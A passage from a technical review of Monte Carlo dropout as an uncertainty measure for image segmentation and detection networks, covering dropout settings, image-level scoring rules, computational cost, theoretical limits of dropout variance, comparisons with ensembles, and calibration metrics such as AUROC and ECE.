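The term "MC dropout" does not specify a particular uncertainty map. *Accuracy, Uncertainty, and Adaptability of Automatic Myocardial ASL Segmentation using Deep CNN* (Do, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used MC dropout to outline heart muscle in magnetic resonance images, with settings very different from those of the studies above.

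| Study | Position of dropout | Dropout rate | Passes | Main uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | After every convolutional layer | 0.2 | 50 | Entropy, or variance of raw scores |
| DeVries and Taylor | Central layers only | 0.5 | 20 | Predictive entropy |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* | One layer just before the output layers | 0.3 | 30 | Mutual information |
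| Do and colleagues | After each change of resolution | 0.5 | 1,115 | Standard deviation |

The most detailed measurements of what these settings do come from object detection, in which a network draws a labelled box around each object. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, added dropout to three detectors and varied its position, its rate and the number of passes. To score how well uncertainty ranked the detections, they discarded the most uncertain ones first and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. A perfect ranking discards every false detection before any correct one. They also reported the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency.

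For the detector RT-DETRx, moving a single dropout layer from the first possible position to the last raised the ranking score from 0.822 to 0.894 and lowered the ECE from 0.073 to 0.042. For YOLOv8x, the same move raised the ranking score from 0.725 to 0.824 but slightly worsened the ECE, from 0.057 to 0.064. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, the early position was slightly better on both measures. These figures are averages over all workable settings, so they show a tendency, not the best result possible at each position. No position was best for all three networks, so engineers have to test positions on their own network.

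A higher dropout rate makes the passes differ more, but the extra spread is not necessarily informative. In Faster R-CNN, rates near 0.1 gave the best detection accuracy, and rates near 0.3 reduced it considerably without a matching improvement in the uncertainty estimates. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (Zeevi, Staib and Onofrey, 2025) tested six rates from 0.01 to 0.32 on medical images. Low rates generally gave better-calibrated uncertainty, but the best rate depended on the organ and the part of the network. Higher rates worked better for the liver, and lower rates worked better for the lungs. For liver tumours, high rates worked better in the encoder, the half of the network that condenses the image into features, and low rates worked better in the decoder, which turns those features back into a full-size map.

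The number of passes affects the map more predictably, because it controls only the sampling error. Do and colleagues ran 16,384 passes on one image and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them to see how much the uncertainty score varied. With more than a thousand passes, the score typically varied by less than 2%, and they considered about a hundred sufficient. This agrees with statistical theory. For roughly bell-shaped values, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from T passes is about 1/√(2T), or 22% for 10 passes, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000.

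Müller and colleagues, by contrast, saw only a minor effect when they varied the number of passes between 5 and 20. The two results are compatible because noise in the individual values can leave their ranking largely unchanged, especially if some detections are far more uncertain than others. Noise matters more when the values are compared with a fixed limit. The variance formula above also gives, on average, only (T − 1)/T of the true variance, so it is 10% too low at ten passes and 2% too low at fifty. An engineer who sets a limit with one number of passes should therefore keep using that number.

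### Dropout added after training, and other ways to disturb a network

Many strong segmentation networks come already trained, often without dropout where an engineer would want it. *Confidence is Not Reliability* cites Ledda and colleagues to justify adding dropout to such networks after training. But their evidence came from regression and depended on rescaling the uncertainty with validation data, so it is not enough to justify doing so for segmentation.

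Zeevi and colleagues tested the shortcut on segmentation by inserting dropout into trained networks for the liver, prostate and lungs, without retraining them, and averaging 30 passes. They measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. For the whole liver, the lungs and two zones of the prostate, Dice changed by less than 1% from that of the undisturbed network. It fell by 11.7% for liver tumours, the hardest of the five targets (starting Dice 0.606), where a reliable uncertainty map would be most useful.

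They attribute such damage to the way ordinary dropout alters feature maps, the grids of values inside a convolutional network that correspond to positions in the image. Setting scattered values to zero adds speckle, which creates false edges and breaks up real ones. Their alternative, frequency dropout, uses a Fourier transform to express each feature map as a sum of waves, removes some of the waves at random and transforms the rest back. This changes texture across the whole map but leaves most shapes intact. With frequency dropout, liver tumour accuracy rose by 3.5% instead of falling, and the best settings gave better-calibrated uncertainty on all the tasks. However, accuracy on one prostate zone fell by 1.0%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary dropout, and neither change was statistically significant.

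DropBlock addresses a related weakness. Neighbouring values in a feature map carry much the same information, so a network can largely fill in a single missing value from those around it. DropBlock removes whole patches instead. Stochastic depth removes even larger parts, and works in networks made of residual blocks, which compute

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l),

where x_l is the input to block l and F_l is the change that the block makes to it. In each pass, stochastic depth randomly skips some of the changes F_l and passes x_l on as it is. Müller and colleagues extend the variational argument for dropout to this case, while acknowledging that the KL divergence has the same mathematical gap.

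In their comparison, most of stochastic depth's apparent advantage over ordinary dropout in ranking came from the settings and not from the method. In the best setting they found for each method on YOLOv8x, dropout had a ranking score of 0.668 and an ECE of 0.060, DropBlock 0.771 and 0.063, and stochastic depth 0.778 and 0.035. Dropout had the highest detection accuracy, with a mean average precision of 0.505, against 0.473 for DropBlock and 0.496 for stochastic depth. These settings differed in position, rate and the confidence threshold for counting a detection. When dropout and stochastic depth each acted only on the last layer, their average ranking scores were 0.824 and 0.826, and both had an ECE of 0.064.

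DropBlock was the most sensitive to where it was placed. On RT-DETRx, its ranking score was 0.897 in the last layer and 0.197 in the first, where the detector practically stopped working. The comparison did not include Concrete Dropout, so it does not show whether learning the keep probabilities would make some of this tuning unnecessary.

*U-SEG* (2026), a large study of segmentation across datasets, networks and prediction methods, similarly found that MC dropout and related methods can give useful uncertainty estimates under many conditions. It also concluded that engineers have to make sure those conditions hold before relying on the estimates.

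### From a map to one score per image

Some decisions concern the whole image, such as whether to slow down in dense fog or which scans a doctor should check. These decisions require a rule that turns the uncertainty map into one number.

The usual rule is to average the uncertainty over all pixels, which can hide a small object with high uncertainty. Suppose a sofa fills 1% of an image and has an uncertainty of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rest of the image has 0.05. The average is 0.0585, so a harmless image with an uncertainty of 0.06 everywhere would rank as more suspicious.

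Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, made the first systematic comparison of the alternatives. They computed predictive entropy from ten MC dropout passes, divided it by its maximum so that every map ran from 0 to 1, and tested the rules on ten pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, including street scenes, tissue samples and crops. They judged each rule by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The plain average performed close to chance in six of the ten pairings.

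Some alternatives use only the brightest pixels. One slides a window over the map and takes the highest average within it, so that a compact bright region counts in full. Another averages only the pixels above a fixed limit, so the score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a limit of 0.7, a map with two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 scores 0.9. If both values rise by 0.1, the second pixel also passes the limit and the score falls to 0.875. Rules of this kind had the lowest average rank for detecting unfamiliar images.

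Rules that use the predicted labels did better. They average the uncertainty within each predicted class, excluding the background, and then average across classes, weighting them equally or by area. This prevents a large, easy background from diluting the score. Both weightings were among the best at detecting unfamiliar images.

Guarino and colleagues also proposed measuring the pattern of the uncertainty instead of its amount. For each pixel i they compute a weight w_i between 0 and 1 that describes the small neighbourhood around it, for example how many sharp edges it contains. The score is

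Σ_i u_i w_i / Σ_i u_i,

where u_i is the uncertainty of pixel i, so it gives the share of all uncertainty that lies in neighbourhoods of that type. In the street-scene test, the network had learned from images of the video game GTA V, and the unfamiliar images were real photographs from Cityscapes. The uncertainty in the game images followed crisp lines, whereas in the photographs it was blurred. The edge score alone separated the two groups clearly, and it did so by falling on the unfamiliar images. An alarm that only looked for high values of this score would have missed them.

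To combine the rules, they fitted a statistical model to the scores of familiar images and flagged any image whose combination of scores was improbable under it. The combined rule ranked in the leading group with the two class-based rules. However, it needs a representative set of familiar images for fitting, and it did poorly at separating familiar from unfamiliar images on one collection of tissue samples. The test sets were also small, with only 25 or 26 familiar images in five of the ten pairings.

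The best rule for finding bad segmentations averages only the most uncertain pixels, with the number depending on how much of the image the predicted objects cover. The plain average came last. The class average weighted by area, one of the best rules for detecting unfamiliar images, did poorly here because it gives little weight to small objects, where many errors occurred. An engineer therefore has to decide what the score should detect before choosing how to calculate it.

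The choice of rule had a similar effect when Guarino and colleagues replaced MC dropout with maximum softmax probability, ensembles or randomly altered copies of the input. A poor result for MC dropout on whole images may therefore be due to the averaging rather than the repeated passes.

A simpler method, used by Do and colleagues, is to sum the values in the map and divide by the size of the predicted region. On 144 test images from six patients, this score explained 64% of the variation in how much the Dice coefficient differed between passes. DeVries and Taylor used a more elaborate method, training a second network to predict the quality of a segmentation from the image, the predicted outline and the uncertainty map. Including a map improved this network's predictions, but a map from 20 dropout passes helped no more than one from a single ordinary pass. The network's AUROC for recognising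 failed segmentations was 79.8% without a map, 88.1% with the MC dropout map and 88.4% with a single-pass map of maximum softmax probability.

### The cost of repeated passes

If dropout acts throughout the network, T passes require T times the computation of one. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 × 480 pixel image on their graphics processor. They report that 50 passes often slow such a network down by a factor of 50, which would mean 7.5 seconds per image. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time. Hardware has become much faster since 2017, but networks have also grown.

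Running the passes in parallel saves time if a single image leaves part of the processor idle. Do and colleagues cut their running time considerably this way, but gained little beyond about 256 copies of an image at once. Their images measured only 96 by 96 pixels, so 256 copies contain about as many pixels as one Cityscapes photograph. A full-size street image may already use the whole processor, and Kendall and Gal found that limited memory made it hard to run their passes in parallel.

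Predictive entropy and mutual information can be computed from two running totals for each pixel, one of the class probabilities and one of the entropies, so each pass can be discarded after it is added. This avoids storing the full softmax outputs of every pass, which would take about 8 gigabytes at standard precision for 50 passes over a Cityscapes image.

The most effective saving comes from the position of dropout. Everything before the first active dropout layer gives the same result in every pass, so the computer can calculate it once, store the features and repeat only the rest. If a fraction a of the computation comes before that layer, the total cost in units of one ordinary pass is

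a + T(1 − a).

When 95% of the computation comes before the first dropout layer and is run only once, 50 passes take about 3.5 times as much computation as one. Kendall and Gal point out that MC dropout is practical in networks where only the last few layers contain dropout. The single late dropout layer in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* would allow the same saving.

The drawback is that the passes cannot differ in the features they share. If the early layers produce features for a sofa that resemble those of road, the passes can differ only in how the late layers label those features.

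## Whether disagreement between passes tracks missing knowledge

According to premise 2, the passes disagree about an input because the model has not learned enough about it. If so, the spread should be small where the training data determine the answer and large where they do not, and it should shrink as data accumulate. For a single linear unit, the spread has an exact formula, so these predictions are easy to check.

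### The spread of one linear unit

A linear unit multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. With dropout on the inputs and the usual division by the keep probability p, one stochastic pass returns

f = Σ_i w_i x_i z_i / p,

where each z_i is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The z_i are independent and each has variance p(1 − p), so the variance between passes is

Var(f) = ((1 − p)/p) Σ_i w_i² x_i².

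With two weights of 1, two inputs of 1 and p = 0.8, the unit outputs 2.5 if dropout keeps both inputs (probability 0.64), 1.25 if it keeps only one (0.32) and 0 if it keeps neither (0.04). The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The formula contains only the keep probability, the weights and the inputs. Doubling both inputs quadruples the variance, even if the training set contained many inputs of that size. As with the variance of a single weight, more data can change this variance only by changing the learned weights.

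An exact Bayesian treatment of a linear model behaves differently. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the posterior covariance of the weights as (XᵀX + I)⁻¹ when the noise and the prior both have variance 1, where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Suppose all 99 training examples have the input (1, 0). The posterior variance is then 1/100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, since the data contain no information about the second. The predictive variance due to uncertainty about the weights is therefore 0.01 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 1 at the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

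Dropout reverses the order, giving the unfamiliar input a variance of zero and the familiar one about 0.6 at p = 0.8. Weight decay shrinks the second weight to zero because no training example counteracts it, and dropping an input with zero weight doesn't change the output.

Deep networks are rarely this extreme. An unfamiliar image usually activates many units shaped by training on familiar images, and their weights are not zero. But the formula still applies to the last layer, so the spread there depends on how strongly those units respond, which may bear little relation to how many similar images the training set contained.

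### More data at a fixed dropout rate

Ian Osband made a related objection in a 2016 workshop paper. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), he objected that the dropout posterior does not concentrate as data accumulate, which is strange behaviour for a Bayesian model. The 2018 paper attributes this to the fixed dropout rate.

Osband's example was a network that estimates the average of some numbers by adding up K weights, each of which dropout may remove. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected the derivation. Without the division by p, every weight converges to ȳ/(Kp − p + 1), where ȳ is the average of the training values, and the variance between passes becomes

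K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)².

This expression does not depend on the number of training values or their noise. Verdoja and Kyrki tested it with 500 weights and 3,200 training values that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the values had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. The true statistical variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of values, so it rises a hundredfold between these two cases, from 0.0003 to 0.03. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect than the noise, increasing the measured variances to 0.214 and 0.249.

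Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the objection to networks of any architecture. They prove that if the dropout rate and weight decay are fixed, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples and duplication does not change that average. They concede that the result is "somewhat contrived". Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that under a fixed prior the weight decay has to fall as the dataset grows, according to λ = p l²/(2Nτ). In Osband's example this makes the problem slightly worse, because weaker decay leaves larger weights and so a larger spread.

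If the spread between passes doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates, it can lead to bad decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, and bases each choice on a single stochastic pass. With a fixed dropout rate, the agent keeps choosing the worse machine some of the time, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With more reasonable approximations of the posterior, they grow only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

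Training a deep network may still reduce the spread between passes by changing the weights. In Kendall and Gal's road-scene test, for example, training on four times as many images reduced the variance between passes by about 30%. In simple statistical models, the same increase in data would reduce the variance by 75%.

### Tuning or learning the rate

One reply to Osband is that the dropout rate does not have to be fixed. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the optimal keep probability approaches 1 as the data grow without limit, so the dropout distribution shrinks to a point. In practice, an engineer can tune the rate on validation data or learn it with *Concrete Dropout*.

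*Deep Insights* also tests learned dropout rates on data from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rate in the first layer was close to zero for all dataset sizes. In the other layers it was near 0.5 with ten data points and between 0.1 and 0.2 with 10,000. Learning the rate made the spread shrink as data was added, but its standard deviation was still above 0.5 with 10,000 points. That is far too large, since an ordinary straight-line fit to 10,000 such points would have a standard error of about 0.01.

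Choosing the dropout rate by the variational objective is also unreliable. *Deep Insights* reports that this gave good rates when the assumed noise was small. When the assumed noise was larger, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better. With a thousand times as much data, the objective and test performance agreed again. One explanation in the chapter is that the prior dominates the objective when data are scarce relative to the size of the network. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate does not guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

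A more important limit for an alarm is that changing the dropout rate does little to change which inputs look most uncertain. In the linear formula, the factor (1 − p)/p multiplies the whole sum, so for given weights a different rate scales every input's uncertainty by the same proportion. An uncertainty map would become brighter or darker, but the same pixels would stand out. Using different rates in different layers can shift the pattern somewhat, but each rate applies to a whole layer, so it cannot be raised for a sofa and lowered for the road beside it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed the mutual information of different inputs into a narrow range. It notes that this might be enough to pick out the single most uncertain input, but uses another method because meaningful absolute values were also needed.

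### A gap in the training data

A curve with a gap in its training data makes it easiest to see whether the spread between passes rises where it should. In 2025, Djupskås and colleagues ran this test on curves made by adding a random quadratic to sin(4x). They drew training inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but left out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2.

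Three models were fitted to the same data: a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled with a Markov chain method.

With more data, all three models came closer to the true curve. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow 95% intervals near the training points and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. At the higher noise level they widened by a similar amount throughout, so the gap still did not stand out. Four random starts gave different mean curves, but the intervals kept the same nearly uniform width.

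A test with two input variables gave the same result. Djupskås and colleagues built a surface with ripples in the middle and trained two models only on points outside a central circle. The Gaussian process had 500 points, and the dropout network, with two layers of 124 units, had 10,000. They chose those numbers so that both models fitted the training data about equally well. Inside the circle, the dropout network made large errors, but its variance was as low as outside it.

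Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts produced the expected shape. The networks agreed where there were data and diverged in the gap, so the combined interval widened there. Leaving dropout out of the training brought the result even closer to the Bayesian models. The useful information came from the differences between networks, which a single network with dropout does not supply.

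These experiments used small networks on artificial regression problems, with one architecture and one dropout rate each. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would take further experiments. The comparison also slightly favours the Gaussian process, since its covariance function builds in the assumption that uncertainty grows away from data. The sampled Bayesian network is the fairer benchmark, and its uncertainty also grew in the data gap.

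### Why the carbon dioxide example looked better

The original evidence from Gal and Ghahramani suggested that disagreement between passes does track missing knowledge. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had the networks predict values well beyond the last measurement. None of the networks continued the yearly cycle correctly. With ordinary dropout, the ReLU network's prediction was poor and came with no indication of uncertainty. With 1,000 stochastic passes, its mean prediction was still poor, but the spread grew with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process.

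The result depended on the type of unit. Gal and Ghahramani also tried tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, and the spread stayed bounded however far they extrapolated. The spread was so narrow that they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

They explain the contrast by the different covariance functions that the two types of unit imply. The linear formula offers a more direct explanation. ReLU outputs keep growing as an input moves away from the data, so the terms w_i² x_i² in the last layer grow too, while tanh outputs are bounded. On this account, the spread in the carbon dioxide example rose because the activations became large. Large activations coincide with missing knowledge when the unfamiliar inputs lie far out in one direction, but an input in the middle of a gap in the data need not produce them. A sofa on a road need not produce them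 either, because its pixels lie in the same range as those of a car.

Djupskås and colleagues also tested inputs beyond the range of their data and, with ReLU units, saw no clear increase in disagreement between passes. They extrapolated only a short way and used far smaller networks, which may account for the difference.

### What one hidden layer cannot represent

Foong and colleagues proved that for some networks the flat spread across a gap is unavoidable. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. The output of such a network is a linear unit whose inputs are the hidden activations h_i(x), so with the usual scaling the variance is

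Var(f(x)) = ((1 − p)/p) Σ_i w_i² h_i(x)².

Each h_i(x) is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex. The variance is a sum of such curves and is therefore convex too, which means that on a straight line between two inputs it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of training data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. Changing the rate, the prior or the training procedure cannot remove this limit, because it holds for all weights and all values of p.

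Dropout can be overconfident between clusters of data because of the approximation it makes, not because of the network. Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points and compared dropout with two close approximations of the exact posterior: a Markov chain method and the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. These two gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, whereas dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data.

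Segmentation networks are much deeper, and depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues also prove that a network with two hidden layers, given the right weights, can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. They trained such a network directly to match a target variance with a bulge in the middle, and it succeeded.

Ordinary dropout training did not find such weights. Between the clusters, the standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, while at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not fix this. When Foong and colleagues started variational training from settings that already had the right mean and variance, the extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared as training continued, so the training objective seems partly responsible.

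They also measured the practical consequences with active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. The data were 11,934 measurements from ship engines, with 14 input variables. Each model started with five labelled points and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point with the highest variance. If variance tracks missing knowledge, this should work better than choosing points at random. The table shows the test error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

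| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing points by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. It tripled the error of dropout networks with one hidden layer and made little difference to those with more. Much as Osband objected, the dropout variance did not shrink in clusters that the model had already sampled heavily, so the model kept choosing points from them and missed other clusters altogether.

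Foong and colleagues consider their results most relevant to problems with few input variables. It is much less clear what lies "between" two groups of training images in the space of all street photographs, and the theorem does not cover convolutional networks. But the results are still a warning for image networks, which may be able to represent the right uncertainty yet never learn it in training.

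### How settings change the spread

Verdoja and Kyrki found that two networks can make the same predictions with very different spreads across dropout passes. They trained small non-linear networks on noisy data whose average was 0.5 for every input. If the last layer had a bias term, which dropout doesn't affect, training set all the weights to zero and the bias to 0.5, so the passes agreed perfectly. Without the bias term, the network had to produce 0.5 from its weights, so the passes disagreed, and the disagreement increased with the dropout rate.

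In further tests on noise-free curves, the spread was wide where the curve was high and narrow where it was near zero, although the data were equally plentiful throughout. Verdoja and Kyrki had seen the same effect in a robotics application. They suggest keeping dropout away from the last layer, since non-linear layers after the dropout can weaken the link between the size of an output and its spread. That advice conflicts with putting dropout only near the output, which is the way to run MC dropout with the least compute.

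The effect of the dropout rate seems to vary between problems. Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the carbon dioxide data had almost the same spread. On image classification, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports extreme sensitivity to the rate. A rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture it tried on CIFAR-10 but performed badly for a larger network on ImageNet, where the paper used 0.05 instead. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* reports that the uncertainty was also unstable with respect to the length of training and the number of trainable parameters, neither of which has much to do with what is missing from the data.

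### Several solutions or variations on one

Deep ensembles also measure disagreement, but between separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg take the standard explanation of the ensembles' success from Fort and colleagues (2020), who studied how the training loss varies with the weights. Networks with different initial weights settle in regions of low loss separated by regions of high loss, and each fits the training set in its own way. Training forces them to agree on the training data but not elsewhere, so they can disagree about a gap in that data or an unfamiliar object.

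The passes of MC dropout are all variations of one trained network. If that network has learned to treat any large flat grey area as road, most of its thinned versions will probably do the same. A network trained from different initial weights may rely on texture or outline instead. This is why the uncertainty of the combined networks of Djupskås and colleagues widened in the gap.

Early benchmarks were consistent with this account. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that MC dropout generally did worse than deep ensembles when the test data differed from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg also report later work finding that the ensembles' lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated, and that methods needing fewer resources can recover much of it. An ensemble of five networks, a common size, also takes five times as much compute to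 train and five times as much storage as a single network.

Neither method was always better in a more recent comparison, Doyle's *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025). Doyle trained small networks to estimate how much a treatment changes a person's outcome, using artificial data for which the true effect is known, and calculated the rank correlation between each method's variance and the actual error. The correlation was 0.83 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.45 for MC dropout when the test data differed strongly from the training data, 0.04 and 0.21 when the difference was moderate, and 0.04 and 0.42 when it was mild. Doyle suggests that in the easier cases the five networks had converged to nearly the same function and so disagreed little, whereas dropout adds randomness whether or not the networks agree.

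The same experiments contain some of the better evidence for premise 2. Doyle's networks have an encoder and separate output layers, and he switched dropout on in one part at a time. Variance from the encoder was higher in regions with few training points, and variance from the output layers was more even. Under the strong shift, encoder variance correlated with the error at 0.53, and output-layer variance at −0.05. Dropout can therefore carry some information about missing data if it acts on the features. In a dataset of real twins, however, the signal was too weak to identify unfamiliar cases reliably.

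Training networks separately does not guarantee that they will disagree either. Osband and colleagues fitted an ensemble to eleven points, ten of which had an output of zero, and found almost no uncertainty anywhere, because all the networks extended the data in the same way. Their remedy is to add a different fixed random network to each member before training. The members still agree on the data, where training compensates for the random network, but differ where there are no data.

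Attempts to make ensembles more efficient tend to lose the diversity that makes them useful. Gillis and Trappenberg describe BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights and differ only by small multiplicative adjustments. They cite Zamyatin and colleagues (2026), who found that these members make almost identical predictions. They also cite Kirsch (2025), who found that disagreement between separately trained large models can collapse, as if each model already contained an ensemble that averages out the differences.

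Model size matters because segmentation networks are far larger than those in most of these experiments. *Deep Insights* recommends large models on the grounds that they can explain the data in more ways and should therefore be less certain away from it. In experiments with Bayesian deep learning, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found instead that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes also with little training data, which is when it should be highest.

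## Ranking errors and stating probabilities

Premise 3 has two halves, ranking and calibration, and each needs its own test.

### AUROC, reliability diagrams and ECE

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The curve plots the share of wrong pixels above an uncertainty threshold against the share of correct pixels above it, at every threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

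An uncertainty signal with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of pixels are wrong, and a threshold flags 90% of them and 5% of the correct pixels. Then only about 15% of the flagged pixels are wrong.

For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. To test calibration on a finite dataset, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number,

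ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin.

Suppose a network labels ten pixels and gives a probability of 0.99 to each of eight correct labels and 0.95 to each of two wrong ones. If the uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence, both wrong pixels are more uncertain than all the correct ones, so the AUROC is 1. But labels with a probability of 0.95 should be wrong one time in twenty, and here both are wrong. With ten equal bins, all the pixels fall into the top one, which has an average confidence of 0.982 and an accuracy of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.182. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE rises to 0.198, so the value depends on the binning. Conversely, a network that gives every label a probability of 0.8 and is right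 80% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Guo and colleagues found that large networks were usually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. They suggest that this comes from the training loss, because once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their training runs, the loss on test images rose late in training while the classification error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved.

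### Two measures for a yes-or-no alarm

An alarm has to divide an image into certain and uncertain parts, and Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed measures that apply to this decision. They cut each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch counts as accurate if more than half of its labels are correct, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Let n_ac be the number of accurate and certain patches, n_ic the number of inaccurate and certain ones, and n_iu the number of inaccurate and uncertain ones. Then

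p(accurate given certain) = n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic),

p(uncertain given inaccurate) = n_iu / (n_ic + n_iu).

The first formula gives the accuracy of the patches that the alarm does not flag, and the second gives the share of inaccurate patches that it flags. Neither penalises false alarms, so a threshold of zero, which flags every patch, scores 100% on the second. Mukhoti and Gal therefore add a third measure, the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

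They tested DeepLab-v3+, a convolutional segmentation network, on Cityscapes, using four dropout layers with a rate of 0.5. The threshold was the mean uncertainty on the validation images.

| Network and score | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate | Share of patches handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout, entropy | 95.3% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 98.7% | 89.6% | 78.6% |
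| MC dropout, mutual information | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.7% |

MC dropout with predictive entropy caught many more errors than the entropy of the network without dropout. A mean threshold lets each method flag a different share of patches. If the three figures in each row come from the same patch counts, they imply that MC dropout with predictive entropy flagged about 29% of patches, the network without dropout about 38%, and mutual information about 20%. Flagging more patches would then not explain why MC dropout with predictive entropy caught more errors than the network without dropout. Mutual information, which should isolate missing knowledge, missed a third of the inaccurate patches, though its lower flagging rate may explain part of this.

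### High AUROC on brain tumours

*Confidence is Not Reliability* shows that good ranking over a whole scan can hide a failure in one region. It compared two networks on magnetic resonance scans of 126 patients with brain tumours, using 20 stochastic passes and a dropout rate of 0.2. The researchers took an already trained SegResNet and activated dropout only at test time. They trained UNet-Res with dropout from the start, as the Bayesian derivation requires.

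In both networks, predictive entropy ranked wrong voxels (three-dimensional pixels) well above correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.975. The networks differed most on the enhancing tumour, the part that appears bright on a scan after an injection of contrast agent and that doctors use to judge whether treatment is working.

| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
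| Mean entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| ECE, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |
| ECE, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |

UNet-Res was much less accurate on the enhancing tumour, yet its entropy there was close to zero, at 0.054. In natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of a voxel with a probability of 0.99.

The paper notes that the large number of easy voxels may inflate the AUROC. Suppose that 98% of the correct voxels are background with almost no uncertainty, and that the other 2% and all the errors lie around the tumour. Even if the uncertainty there is pure noise, the AUROC is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

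The ECE of 0.915 largely reflects the choice of voxels, so it is less alarming than it looks. Because 98.5% of voxels had an average tumour probability below 0.05, the researchers left out most of the background. They kept the voxels with a probability above 0.1 and added every voxel that was truly tumour. Every included voxel with a probability below 0.1 is therefore tumour, while its predicted probability is near zero, so it contributes a gap of almost 1.

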